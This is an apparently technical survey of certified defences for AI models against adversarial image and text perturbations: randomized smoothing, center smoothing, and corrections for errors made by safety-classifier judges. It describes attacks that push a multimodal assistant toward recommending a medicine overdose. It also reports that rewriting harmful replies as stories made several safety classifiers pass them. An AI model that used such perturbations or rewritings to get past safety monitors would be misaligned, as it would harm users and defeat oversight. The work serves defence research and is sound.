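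The last row uses the common image perturbation budget of 8/255 per colour value, and its bounds are vacuous. Lowering the total variation bound to 0.38 would require a σ of 12.2, and no photograph would be recognisable under that much noise.

The event bound is much more useful for rare harms than any of the single distances. At ε = σ, it limits a 1-in-10,000 event to 33 in 10,000. Someone who kept only one of the other numbers and threw away the rest could prove far less:

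| What one knows | Most harmful replies per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Event bound | 33 |
| Rényi divergence of order 4 is at most 2 | 45 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 is at most 1 | 132 |
| KL is at most 0.5 | 861 |
| TV is at most 0.38 | 3,830 |

No Rényi order gives a limit below about 44 here. Total variation also loses information about labels. Pinot and colleagues show that the most probable label cannot change if its lead over the next one is at least twice the total variation bound. A lead cannot exceed 1, so this argument fails once the bound passes 0.5, at ε = 1.35σ. The event bound has no such cutoff, and it gives a label with probability 0.9999 a radius of 3.72σ.

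Max-divergence would give the best protection for rare harms, but it is infinite under Gaussian noise because exp(r·t − r²/2) increases without limit as t grows. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, makes it finite. If each colour value gets Laplace noise of scale b, the density ratio is at most exp(s/b), where s is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. If the noise has the same standard deviation as before, 0.5, and the attacker changes one value by 0.5, a 1-in-10,000 event can rise to at most 4.1 in 10,000. But if the attacker spreads a change of the same ℓ₂ size evenly over the whole photograph, s is 194 and the ratio can be as large as e⁵⁴⁹.

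### Why the bounds cannot improve without knowledge of the model

Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the label probabilities alone. For any change beyond the radius, some base classifier matches those probabilities but gives a different majority label after the change. The classifier in their proof splits the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, like the threshold rule for overdoses. The whole-distribution bounds are also exact for at least one generator, an image program that returns its noisy input unchanged.

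Real models are unlikely to be so unfavourable. A model that ignored the photograph would have no shift, but the formulas would still give 0.38. Extra information about the smoothed model can therefore improve the result. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues point out that the region certified by the standard method can be arbitrarily small compared with the true safe region, even when the certified radius is near-optimal. They enlarge the certified region without changing the noise by also using the rate at which the smoothed probabilities change around the input.

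### Origins in differential privacy

The idea of certifying a large network by adding noise came from research on privacy. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treated a picture as a database and its pixels as the records. If noise can hide a change to one record, it can also hide a small change to a picture. Privacy researchers already knew that no later calculation weakens such a guarantee, so the method works for networks of any design. The paper gave the first certified defence for a large network (Google's Inception) on ImageNet, a standard collection of full-sized photographs.

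PixelDP can add the noise to the picture or to the numbers inside the network after an early layer. In the second case, the noise has to grow in proportion to how much the earlier layers can amplify a change in the picture. The guarantee also requires that no connection carry information around the noise. A multimodal assistant could easily break this condition, for example if its image encoder gets the noisy photograph but a separate tool reads the label from the clean one.

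The privacy guarantee P(S) ≤ k·Q(S) + b limits the probability after the perturbation to a straight-line function of the probability before it, p = Q(S). The exact limit, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r), is a curve. At r = 1, the line with k = 25 and b = 0.00077 touches the curve at p = 0.0001, where both give a limit of 0.0033. The line with k = 1 and b = 0.38 is the total variation bound. For most values of p, any single line gives a looser limit than the curve. Cohen and colleagues used the exact curve instead of the privacy formulas and obtained much larger radii.

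Two 2019 papers generalized the connection to privacy. In *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues defined robustness through output distributions, as their 2021 paper does, and placed almost no restriction on what the outputs are. They also distinguished a system that runs the network once on a noisy input and returns the output from one that averages many runs into a new, stable classifier. The single noisy run is enough for free-form replies, since there is nothing to average. In *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Yger and colleagues showed that Mironov's Rényi differential privacy and robustness measured by Rényi divergence are formally the same condition. A privacy proof for a noisy calculation is therefore also a robustness proof, as long as closeness is defined the same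 way for databases as for images.

The Neyman–Pearson argument needs a simple density ratio, which many kinds of noise don't have. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham et al., 2020) allows arbitrary noise and needs no access to the model's internals. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) explains that this method replaces the set of noisy distributions an attacker can reach with a larger, simpler set, consisting of all distributions within given divergences of the original. Because the certificate must hold for the larger set, it remains valid but may be looser. It becomes exact if one uses the remainder b for every possible factor k, which amounts to using all the straight lines that touch the curve. These remainders, known as hockey-stick divergences, are hard to calculate for most noise, so Dvijotham and colleagues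 used them only for Gaussian noise. KL and Rényi divergences are easier to compute.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) applies this approach to attacks that alter both a classifier's training data and the picture it later receives. Rose and Oprea train on random subsets of the data and add noise to pictures and labels. The exact density ratio for this mixture is too complicated to handle, so they bound a divergence for each part separately and combine the results. The same approach would also suit a generator whose inputs need different kinds of noise. For example, Gaussian noise can't be added to a typed question, so its tokens must be randomly masked or replaced instead.

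### Several noisy looks

Suppose the parent sends photographs of the front and back of the bottle, and the attacker may change each by 0.5. With σ = 0.5 for both, adding the two total variation bounds gives 0.77. This is too pessimistic. Independent Gaussian noise on two photographs behaves like Gaussian noise on one longer list of pixel values, so the squares of the ratios ε/σ add:

r² = (ε₁/σ₁)² + (ε₂/σ₂)² + …

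In this case r is √2, so the total variation distance is at most 0.52 and the KL divergence is at most 1. The probability of an event can rise from 1 in 10,000 to at most 106 in 10,000.

The same rule applies to a system that looks at one photograph several times with fresh noise. Two looks at σ = 0.5 reveal as much as a single look at σ = 0.35, and N looks at σ reveal as much as a single look at σ/√N. The rule holds even when the system chooses each look based on earlier ones. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves this by describing a noisy calculation with a trade-off curve. For each false-alarm rate, the curve gives the lowest miss rate that any test for telling the two inputs apart can achieve. For Gaussian noise, the curve is one minus the event bound.

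*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) applies this result to robustness. Its system first makes a very noisy copy of a picture and uses it to compute a mask that marks the relevant parts. It then makes a second noisy copy of the masked picture and combines the two copies. The values of 1/σ² for the two copies must add up to a fixed total, which the designer splits between them. For an overall σ of 0.5, the first copy could use σ = 1, which leaves σ ≈ 0.58 for the second.

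The mask helps against an attacker who can change every pixel value by a small amount. If it keeps one value in sixteen and blacks out the rest, the ℓ₂ size of the largest possible change falls to a quarter, so a quarter of the noise gives the same protection in the second look. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, masking raised ordinary accuracy by 1 to 15 percentage points on two smaller image datasets and certified accuracy by up to 1.6 points on ImageNet. Masking does not reduce the noise needed when the attacker is instead limited by ℓ₂ distance, because the whole change can go into the visible pixel values.

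If the system chooses the best σ for each photograph, the proof must cover that choice. A changed photograph could lead the system to choose a different σ, and the choice reveals something about the clean picture. Lyu and colleagues report that one earlier method did this soundly but with only minor gains, while others were unsound because their proofs left out the step that chooses the noise. The choice is safe if it depends only on noisy copies of the photograph that are already counted in the total.

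### Noise inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) turns this process into a long series of noisy observations of a real photograph. At each step, the diffusion model predicts a clean picture from the current noisy one. The program mixes this prediction with the real photograph, then adds fresh Gaussian noise. An attacker's influence on the step is measured by the square of the largest shift they could cause in the mixture, divided by the variance of the fresh noise.

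The amount of noise can depend on earlier steps, so the total privacy loss isn't known in advance. A privacy filter tracks this total for each pixel and stops the model from using the real photograph once the next step would exceed the limit. The model then finishes the picture without it. Shpilevskiy and colleagues prove that the whole process has the same guarantee as adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ once.

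The method uses the generated picture to choose a label, but the guarantee already holds for the picture itself. All the bounds above therefore apply to the distribution of generated pictures, and to any reply that another model generates from one. The method is one of the few certified defences that include a modern generator.

### What the noise costs

These bounds don't apply to the base model when it runs without the noise. They also don't limit how much the smoothed model's replies can differ from the base model's. For example, a smoothed model that always outputs "I can't read this label" has a total variation of 0 under every attack.

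Useful answers depend on how much of the picture survives the noise. On ImageNet, where a smoothed classifier has to choose among 1,000 labels, Cohen and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy at the radius shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% at 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 12% at 3.0 |

These classifiers were trained on noisy pictures. Ordinary training data contains almost nothing like a photograph this noisy, so a model trained only on that data may do worse. Reading the dose on a medicine label is also harder than recognising a bottle, because a few small strokes separate 5 ml from 50 ml.

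Pinot and colleagues ran a less demanding test on CIFAR-10, a collection of thumbnail pictures with ten labels. Their classifier was right more than 82% of the time on a single noisy run, and they could guarantee 45% accuracy against changes of size 0.5. Most of the gap comes from possibilities the proof has to allow for, so attacks of that size may succeed less often than the gap suggests.

Removing the noise before the picture reaches the model is an obvious remedy, and it doesn't weaken the guarantee. The denoiser uses only the noisy picture, so the data-processing inequality covers it and any cropping or sharpening that follows. A developer can therefore put a denoiser in front of an existing model without retraining the model.

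The improvement is real but limited. Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested several denoisers with a classifier that labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly:

| σ | Denoising in a single step | Guided diffusion, best version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.5 | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| 2.0 | 46.8% | 48.0% |

At σ = 1.0, both methods did far better than the 44% that Cohen and colleagues reported, but they used a much stronger classifier. The original classifier still lost more than 18 points at that noise level and about 40 points at σ = 2.0. The difference between the two denoisers is less certain because the test used only 250 pictures, and the largest gap, at σ = 1.5, was 12 pictures.

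Denoisers also invent detail. Shpilevskiy and colleagues note that their method may turn a blurry dog into a detailed cat. In the medicine bottle example, a denoiser might similarly produce a sharp, convincing "50 ml" where the label reads 5 ml. The bounds would still hold, because they limit only how much an attacker can change the distribution of such mistakes. Measuring how often the mistakes happen without an attacker requires testing on noisy photographs.

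### Asking again and again

All the probabilities so far refer to a single reply, but an attacker can ask the same question many times and keep the worst answer. Suppose again that ε = σ = 0.5 and that the smoothed model recommends an overdose once in 10,000 replies to the original photograph. If the program adds fresh noise every time, the chance of seeing at least one overdose grows as follows:

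| Number of replies | Original photograph | Changed photograph, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 96% |

It takes about 100 replies to reach a 1% chance of an overdose with the original photograph, but four may be enough with the changed one. The limits in the last column hold even if the attacker studies each reply and then alters the photograph again within the budget, because the single-reply bound applies to every permitted change.

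The composition rule gives a much weaker result for the replies taken together. A hundred noisy copies at σ = 0.5 reveal as much about the photograph as one copy at σ = 0.05, so the total variation between the two collections of 100 replies can be practically 1. Someone who reads all 100 may be able to tell which photograph the model received, although each reply on its own reveals little. The rule alone also guarantees almost nothing about the final answer of a system that generates 100 replies from separate noisy copies and lets a second model pick one. The table still limits the probability that this answer is an overdose to at most 28%, because the chosen reply can be an overdose only if at least one candidate is.

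A developer can avoid part of this loss by adding noise once and using the same noisy copy for the whole conversation. The ratio then stays at ε/σ however long the conversation lasts, because every reply depends on that one copy. The event bound now applies to "an overdose appears somewhere in this conversation", and p is the probability of that event for the original photograph. But an attacker who can start a new conversation and upload the photograph again gets another attempt with fresh noise.

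## Can a representative answer, or a category of answers, be certified instead?

The bounds so far apply to a system that generates one reply from one noisy copy of the photograph. They loosen quickly once the attacker's change approaches the size of the noise. A developer can avoid some of this looseness by having the system generate many replies and return the most typical one, or report only the category that most of them belong to. An attacker then has to shift most of the replies, instead of a few, to change the result.

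### Returning the most typical output

Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing finds such a typical output. It treats each output the model might give to a noisy photograph as a point, with similar outputs close together under the chosen distance d. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the probability. Like a median, this centre barely moves when a few outputs are very far away, whereas an average would shift towards them.

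In practice, the program works with samples:

1. It runs the model on n noisy copies of the photograph (usually 10,000) and picks the output whose median distance to the others is smallest.
2. It generates n fresh outputs and checks that the ball around the chosen output still holds about half of them. If not, it abstains.
3. To certify the result, it generates m more outputs (up to a million) and measures how far each is from the chosen one.
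4. It finds the radius R̂ that covers a share q of these outputs. The certified distance is a fixed multiple of R̂.

The share q must be well above one half because an attack can push outputs out of the ball. To keep a share of at least ½ + Δ after the attack, the ball must hold a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε/σ) before it, by the Gaussian event bound. The margin Δ, which Kumar and Goldstein usually set to 0.05, allows for sampling error in the choice of the centre. They also add √(ln(1/α)/(2m)) to the required share, with α = 0.005, to allow for sampling error in the measured distances.

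For ε = σ and m = 10,000, the first part is Φ(0.126 + 1) = 0.870 and the second is 0.016, so q is 0.886. The table shows how quickly the requirement tightens for larger attacks:

| Size of the change, ε | Share of outputs the ball must hold | Outputs that may lie outside it, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 75.1% | about 2,500 |
| σ | 88.6% | about 1,140 |
| 1.5σ | 96.4% | about 360 |
| 2σ | 99.95% | about 5 |

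Certification fails just beyond ε = 2.01σ because q exceeds 1. Increasing m to 1,000,000 samples helps a little, lowering the required share at 2σ to 98.5%.

### Where the factors of two, three and ten come from

Let c be the smoothed output for the original photograph and c′ the smoothed output for the changed one. Suppose a ball of radius R around c holds more than half of the outputs for every permitted change. By definition, c′ is the centre of the smallest ball, with radius r, that holds at least half of the outputs for the changed photograph.

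For the changed photograph, the ball around c holds more than half of the outputs and the ball around c′ holds at least half. Together that is more than 100%, so the balls must overlap and share some output y. The triangle inequality then gives

d(c, c′) ≤ d(c, y) + d(y, c′) ≤ R + r

The ball around c holds more than half of the outputs, so the smallest ball that holds half cannot be larger. Therefore r is at most R, and the smoothed output moves by at most 2R. The proof assumes only the event bound about the model, so it also applies to models that sample their replies.

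Finding the smallest ball exactly is NP-complete for a general distance, so the program considers only sampled outputs as centres. This at most doubles the radius. If the best ball has radius r, any two outputs inside it are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r around any of them covers the rest. The bound becomes R̂ + 2R̂ = 3R̂.

LPIPS, the perceptual distance for images, obeys the triangle inequality only up to a factor of two, so two outputs in the best ball can be 2·(r + r) = 4r apart. The overlap argument introduces another factor of two, which gives 2·(R̂ + 4R̂) = 10R̂.

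In the medicine example, suppose noisy copies of the photograph lead to "Give 5 ml" 55% of the time, "Give one teaspoon" 35% and "Give 50 ml" 10%. As before, the two correct replies are 0.1 apart and each is at distance 1 from the overdose. The program picks "Give 5 ml". At ε = σ, the ball must contain 88.6% of the replies, so it has to include the teaspoon replies but can leave out the overdoses. R̂ is therefore 0.1 and the certified distance is 0.3, so no permitted attack can turn the returned reply into the overdose (with 99% confidence, since the method relies on samples).

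If the overdose share were 12% instead of 10%, the ball would have to include some overdoses. R̂ would jump to 1, and the bound would be vacuous because no two replies are more than 1 apart.

The certificate covers the returned reply, not the distribution it came from. An attack at ε = σ could raise the share of noisy replies that recommend an overdose from 10% to as much as 39% without changing the returned reply. The certificate therefore protects a parent who sees only the returned reply, but it doesn't cover a system that shows the reply to a single noisy copy or passes all the candidates to another program.

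### Faces and generated pictures

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on a program that draws a box around a face. They measured the distance between two boxes as one minus their overlap, where overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For changes of up to 0.5 in ℓ₂ distance, with ε = 2σ, the median certified distance over 50 photographs stayed below 0.2. For about half of the photographs or more, the box after an attack must therefore overlap the original smoothed box by at least 80%.

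The detector was already very stable under this noise. Because of the factor of three, a certified distance below 0.2 requires an R̂ below 0.067, so nearly all of the 10,000 noisy copies must have produced boxes that overlapped the chosen one by more than 93%. A model that writes paragraphs is unlikely to be as consistent unless the distance ignores differences in wording.

Kumar and Goldstein also certified BigGAN, a program that turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture, using LPIPS as the distance. The guarantee covers changes to this list only up to an ℓ₂ distance of 0.01 to 0.05. If the numbers are standard Gaussian draws, as is usual for such generators, the list has a length of about 11, so the largest change is less than half a per cent of that. They attribute the small radii to the short input, since a photograph spreads the noise over many more values. The smoothed pictures looked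 much like the originals. The result covers only changes to the list of numbers, so it doesn't apply to a changed prompt or photograph.

Averaging all the noisy outputs would be a simpler way to get one stable picture. An attack can provably move this average by at most the total variation bound times the range of possible outputs. For 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures and ε = 2σ, that limit is an ℓ₂ distance of 37.7. Center smoothing gave smaller limits at every attack size tested, because it accounts for how much the outputs for a particular picture vary. It also returns something the model produced, whereas averaging blurs pictures and has no obvious meaning for texts.

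### Treating a whole distribution as the output

Kumar and Goldstein name earth-mover distance (also called Wasserstein distance) as a natural measure when the output is a distribution. Their experiments don't include this case, but we can work out what center smoothing would guarantee.

We can treat the model's entire distribution of replies to each noisy photograph as a single point and measure the distance between these points with W₁. W₁ obeys the triangle inequality, so the proof still works. The smoothed system would find a typical noisy copy and draw its replies from the distribution for that copy. An attack could move this distribution by at most 2R, so the certificate would cover a distribution after all.

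A program can only sample from the distribution of replies, but it can treat a batch of, say, 100 replies as the output instead. The distance between two batches is then the average distance between paired replies, with the replies paired to make this average as small as possible. Because the proof allows random outputs, the certificate for batches is valid even though each batch only approximates its distribution.

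However, two batches can differ by chance, which makes R̂ larger. Suppose any two separately written replies are at least 0.3 apart, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Then two batches are also at least 0.3 apart, even if they come from the same noisy photograph, and the certified distance is at least 0.9. By comparison, a single noisy look guarantees a W₁ of at most 0.38 at ε = σ, without any sampling.

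To beat that figure, R̂ must be below 0.13. This is possible only if the distance treats paraphrases as nearly identical and almost every noisy copy leads to the same mix of meanings. Choosing the centre from 10,000 batches would also require generating a million replies.

### Sorting replies into categories

Seferis and colleagues use an oracle classifier to sort replies into categories instead of using a graded distance. The oracle can label replies as harmful or harmless, or group those that mean the same. They also propose using it for robots, where the model writes commands from a fixed list, such as "gripper-open" or "base-stop", and the oracle only has to correct typing errors.

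In each case, the program adds noise to the image, leaves the text unchanged and counts the labels. Cohen's radius then applies to the majority label.

The method suits robot commands best, because the label is the output that matters there. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) describes a similar case in medicine. Its system adds noise to a medical image, extracts the answer from each of the model's replies and returns the most common answer. The certificate covers that answer but not the reasoning around it, which may change.

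Seferis and colleagues tested only the labels "harmful" and "harmless". They gave LLaVA 1.6, an openly available model that takes images and text as input, 40 harmful requests from earlier research, such as one for a tweet explaining why COVID-19 is a hoax. Each request came with an image, to which they added noise with σ = 0.5. Gemma 2 9B, a language model, acted as the oracle. For most requests, LLaVA usually refused, so the majority label was "harmless", and the researchers could certify that it would stay "harmless" within some radius. Certification failed for other requests. In one of the four cases they plot in detail, LLaVA mostly complied, so there was no refusal to certify.

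With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed about 1.6, even if every reply is harmless. That is far below the 12.2 needed to cover the common budget of 8/255 per colour value.

Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothed system returns a label instead of the model's text. A developer still has to choose a reply to show the parent. The simplest safe choice is to run the oracle on every reply and replace the ones it flags with a refusal. This requires no noise or certificate, and it keeps flagged replies from reaching the parent however much the attacker changes the photograph.

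The noise is more useful when the oracle does not run on live replies, perhaps because it is too slow. The event bound still limits how often the oracle would flag a reply after an attack. If it would flag one reply in 1,000 for the original photograph, it would flag at most 18 in 1,000 after an attack with ε = σ. A certificate for the majority label alone is much weaker, because it guarantees only that most replies would go unflagged.

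### Mistakes by the oracle

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues treats the model and the oracle as one function, so the certificate for the combination holds however inaccurate the oracle is. The certificate alone does not show that most replies are actually harmless.

Seferis and colleagues try to close this gap with a correction. Let p be the true share of harmless replies and q the share that the oracle labels harmless. If the oracle mislabels a fraction e of the replies of each kind, then

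q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and so p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)

This is correct if e is known exactly and is the same for harmful and harmless replies. For example, p is 0.944 when q = 0.90 and e = 0.05.

However, they describe e as a bound on the oracle's error rate, and inserting a bound into this formula is unsafe. Symmetric errors pull the reported share towards one half, so correcting for them pushes it away. When q is above one half, assuming a larger e gives a larger p. Suppose we know only that the oracle is wrong at most 10% of the time. With q = 0.90 and e = 0.10, the formula gives p = 1, which would certify the reply against changes of any size. If the oracle actually makes no mistakes, p is 0.90 and the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.64.

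Their second theorem avoids this problem by using q itself. It states that if e is below one half and q is above one half, then p is at least q. This holds when errors are symmetric, but real oracles often make one kind of mistake more than the other. Suppose half of the replies are harmless, and the oracle recognises all of them but also passes 40% of the harmful ones. It then reports 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 70% as harmless. Its overall error rate is only 20%, yet the theorem would imply that at least 70% of the replies are harmless. With this oracle, a true harmless share of 17% is enough to produce a "harmless" majority.

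Lopsided errors of this size occur in practice. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety oracles on 100 replies, half of which people had labelled harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the replies as stories and checked that people still gave them the same labels. The error rates they measured imply the following reports when the true harmless share is 50%:

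| Oracle | Harmful replies passed | Harmless replies flagged | Reported harmless share | Reported share after rewriting as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 10% | 70% | 83% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 45% | 61% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 4% | 12% | 46% | 42% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 45% | 53% |

On the original replies, three of the four oracles erred on the safe side by reporting too few harmless replies. After the rewriting, three of the four wrongly reported that most replies were harmless. Each error rate comes from only 50 replies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but changing the style alone reversed the direction of the error for two oracles.

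The oracle's prompt can also cause mistakes. The one Seferis and colleagues print includes the model's answer but not the question or the image, so if the answer is "Give 50 ml", the oracle lacks the information needed to identify an overdose.

### From the oracle's verdict to real harm

A correction for lopsided errors has existed since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen worked out how to estimate the share of people with a disease from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. If the oracle passes a fraction s of harmless replies and a fraction f of harmful ones, the true harmless share is

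p = (q − f)/(s − f)

In the example above, this gives (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.50, the correct value. The formula also implies that with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the raw score is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

The error rates must come from human-labelled replies. Lee and colleagues calculate that for an oracle with these error rates and a raw score of 0.3, about 200 labelled replies narrow the uncertainty to a range of 0.1. That may be enough to compare two models, but it cannot show that harm is as rare as one reply in 1,000. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates and their error margins can become unstable when few replies are labelled.

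A certificate doesn't need an exact value of p, only a bound that errs on the safe side. This requires just one error rate. If the oracle catches at least a fraction c of the harmful replies, then

share of harmful replies ≤ share flagged / c

Harmless replies that the oracle flags by mistake only raise this upper bound, so it still holds. If the oracle flags one reply in 1,000 and catches at least half of the harmful ones, at most two in 1,000 are harmful.

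It matters whether this correction comes before or after the step that accounts for the attack. If one first bounds how often the oracle would flag replies to the attacked photograph, correcting for its mistakes afterwards requires its error rates on replies produced under attack, which are hard to know. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety oracles with more than 6,000 human labels of such replies and found that the oracles did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the topic and the model that wrote the reply. Voting among the oracles did not solve the problem, because on some topics they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

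(These results probably make the oracles look worse than they would on a random sample of replies. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify.)

Correcting for the oracle's errors first is safer. The developer estimates the real rate of harm for noisy copies of the original photograph, then applies the event bound to that rate. The bound applies because "the reply is harmful" is an event whether or not an oracle can recognise it. In the example, a harm rate of at most two in 1,000 before the attack can rise to at most 30 in 1,000 at ε = σ. This holds even if the attack produces replies that the oracle always misjudges, because the calculation doesn't use the oracle's verdicts on those replies.

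It remains to show that the oracle catches half of the harmful replies, which is hard because they are so rare. People would have to search for them among thousands of replies that the oracle passed. They could instead skip the oracle and read 3,450 randomly chosen replies to noisy copies. If they find no harm, the true rate is below two in 1,000 with 99.9% confidence. An oracle saves work only if its error rates are already known from similar replies. Lee and colleagues found something similar for ordinary evaluations. On a large collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven models they tested as judges gave a more precise corrected estimate than using the same number of human labels on the answers themselves.

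### Groups of equivalent answers

For open-ended questions, the categories do not exist until the model has replied. Seferis and colleagues' program starts with an empty list and takes the replies one at a time. If the oracle judges that a reply means the same as one already on the list, the program adds a vote to that entry. Otherwise, the reply becomes a new entry. At the end, the program returns the entry with the most votes and calculates the radius from its vote count.

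The same replies therefore determine both which group is largest and how large it is. The Clopper–Pearson interval assumes that the group was fixed before counting. Choosing the largest group afterwards favours groups that are overrepresented in the sample by chance.

Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the label from a first batch of 100 noisy copies and estimating its share from 100,000 new ones. Seferis and colleagues use a single batch for both steps. With only two fixed labels, the harm is small, since the chance of a false certificate rises from 0.1% to at most 0.2%. With 20 fixed labels, the same simple bound is 2%. When the program builds the groups from the replies, there is no fixed number of labels to correct for, and the stated confidence is unproven.

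The program can fix this with little extra sampling. It uses a small first batch to choose a reply, such as "Give 5 ml", and then counts how many replies in a fresh batch the oracle judges equivalent to it. Being judged equivalent to "Give 5 ml" is then a fixed event, so the interval is valid and the event bound applies.

This still does not guarantee that the system will return an equivalent reply after an attack. The overlapping-balls argument shows what is missing. Suppose more than half of the replies to the attacked photograph are equivalent to "Give 5 ml", and more than half are equivalent to whatever the system now returns. At least one reply must then be equivalent to both. If two replies that are equivalent to a third are always equivalent to each other, the returned reply must be equivalent to "Give 5 ml".

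An oracle's judgements of equivalence need not be transitive. It might accept "Give 5 ml" and "Give 5 to 10 ml" as equivalent, and also "Give 5 to 10 ml" and "Give 10 ml", although the last dose is twice the first. A certificate for the group would then allow the returned dose to double. Center smoothing handles such drift better because its bound includes the sum of the distances between successive answers.

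## Can changes to text, or to text and image together, be covered?

The guarantees for generated replies have so far covered only changes to the photograph, not to the parent's question. For text, the attacker may replace up to d tokens of the question. The program then adds noise, and the model answers the noisy question. Two noise kernels are common. A masking kernel replaces each token with a blank marker with probability b, independently of the others. A uniform kernel replaces each token, with probability b, with a different random token from the vocabulary.

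### How far masking lets the output shift

Suppose the attacker has replaced d tokens. With probability b^d, the noise hides all d positions, and the noisy question then looks the same whichever version it came from. If even one of those positions stays visible, the noisy question could have come from only one of the two versions. The two distributions of noisy questions therefore overlap in exactly b^d of their probability, which gives

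TV = 1 − b^d

By the data-processing inequality, the distribution of replies cannot shift by more than this.

| Share of tokens hidden, b | 1 token replaced | 2 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Limiting the shift in the output distribution to 0.41 when five tokens are replaced requires hiding nine tokens in ten. The question "How much of this can I give a six-year-old?" has about 14 tokens, so the model would receive one or two of them.

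This is a serious problem because changing one token can rightly change the answer. Suppose the correct replies for a six-year-old and a two-year-old have nothing in common. The probabilities of answering each question correctly then add up to at most 1 + TV, so at b = 0.9 no model can average more than 55% on the two questions. The budget depends on the number of tokens changed, not on their meaning, so the guarantee also limits changes in the output that should happen.

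Masking also does not protect against rare harms. A model might recommend an overdose whenever it sees the attacker's word, which is not in the original question. At b = 0.9, replacing a single token can raise the overdose rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1,001 in 10,000. Gaussian noise on the photograph limited the same rate to 33 in 10,000 when the attacker's change had size σ.

Under uniform noise, every noisy question can arise from every original, so no probability ratio is infinite, but the ratios can still be very large. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and b = 0.9, replacing one token in the original can make a noisy question about 5,600 times as likely as before, and the limit on the overdose rate is again about 1,001 in 10,000. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that uniform noise never gives a weaker guarantee than masking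 at the same b and starting probability, provided b is at most 1 − 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. Their proof turns masked text into uniformly noisy text by filling the blanks with random tokens and occasionally redrawing a visible one, without using the original text. They also show that uniform noise's advantage over masking vanishes as the vocabulary grows.

### Why the worst case is a knapsack problem

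With Gaussian noise, the probability ratio rises smoothly, so the worst-case generator could use a threshold that selected outcomes with a total probability of exactly p. The ratio takes only a few values for tokens, so moving the threshold from one value to the next may take that total from below p to above it.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, the noise is uniform with b = 0.4, and the attacker changes "six" in the original question to "two".

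| Word the model sees | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "six" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| "ten" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| "two" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

Suppose the system refuses to name a dose with probability 0.9 before the attack. The probability afterwards is lowest if the refusals fall on the words whose probability the attack shrinks most. Refusing on "six" contributes 0.6 before the attack and 0.2 after. Refusing on "ten" contributes 0.2 both times. The remaining 0.1 has to come from refusing half the time on "two", which contributes 0.3 after the attack. The total afterwards is 0.7, so no system that starts at 0.9 can fall below that. The total variation distance of 0.4 would have guaranteed only 0.5.

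This is a fractional knapsack problem. Each noisy text is an item whose weight is its probability before the attack and whose value is its probability after it. The goal is to choose items with a total weight of exactly p and the lowest possible total value, splitting an item if necessary. Taking items in increasing order of value-to-weight ratio is optimal, because replacing any part of a low-ratio item with an equal weight of a higher-ratio one raises the total value.

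A generator that samples its replies can refuse half the time on "two", but a detector that gives a fixed yes-or-no answer for each text cannot. In the example, such a detector reaches 0.9 only by refusing on all three words, so the attack has no effect. Chen and colleagues formulate this stricter version as a 0-1 knapsack problem. Its guarantee is never weaker than that of the fractional version, but solving it can take exponential time, so they use the fractional version for all the certificates they report.

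For a real vocabulary of V tokens, only the d replaced positions matter. Let i be the number of those positions where the noisy text differs from the original, and j the number where it differs from the attacker's version. The ratio is then

(b / ((V − 1)(1 − b)))^(j − i)

All noisy texts with the same i and j can go into the bag as one item, so there are at most (d + 1)² items, however long the prompt is. The result depends on how many tokens the attacker replaces, not on which ones or what replaces them, so one calculation covers every permitted replacement.

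### Certificates for safety detectors

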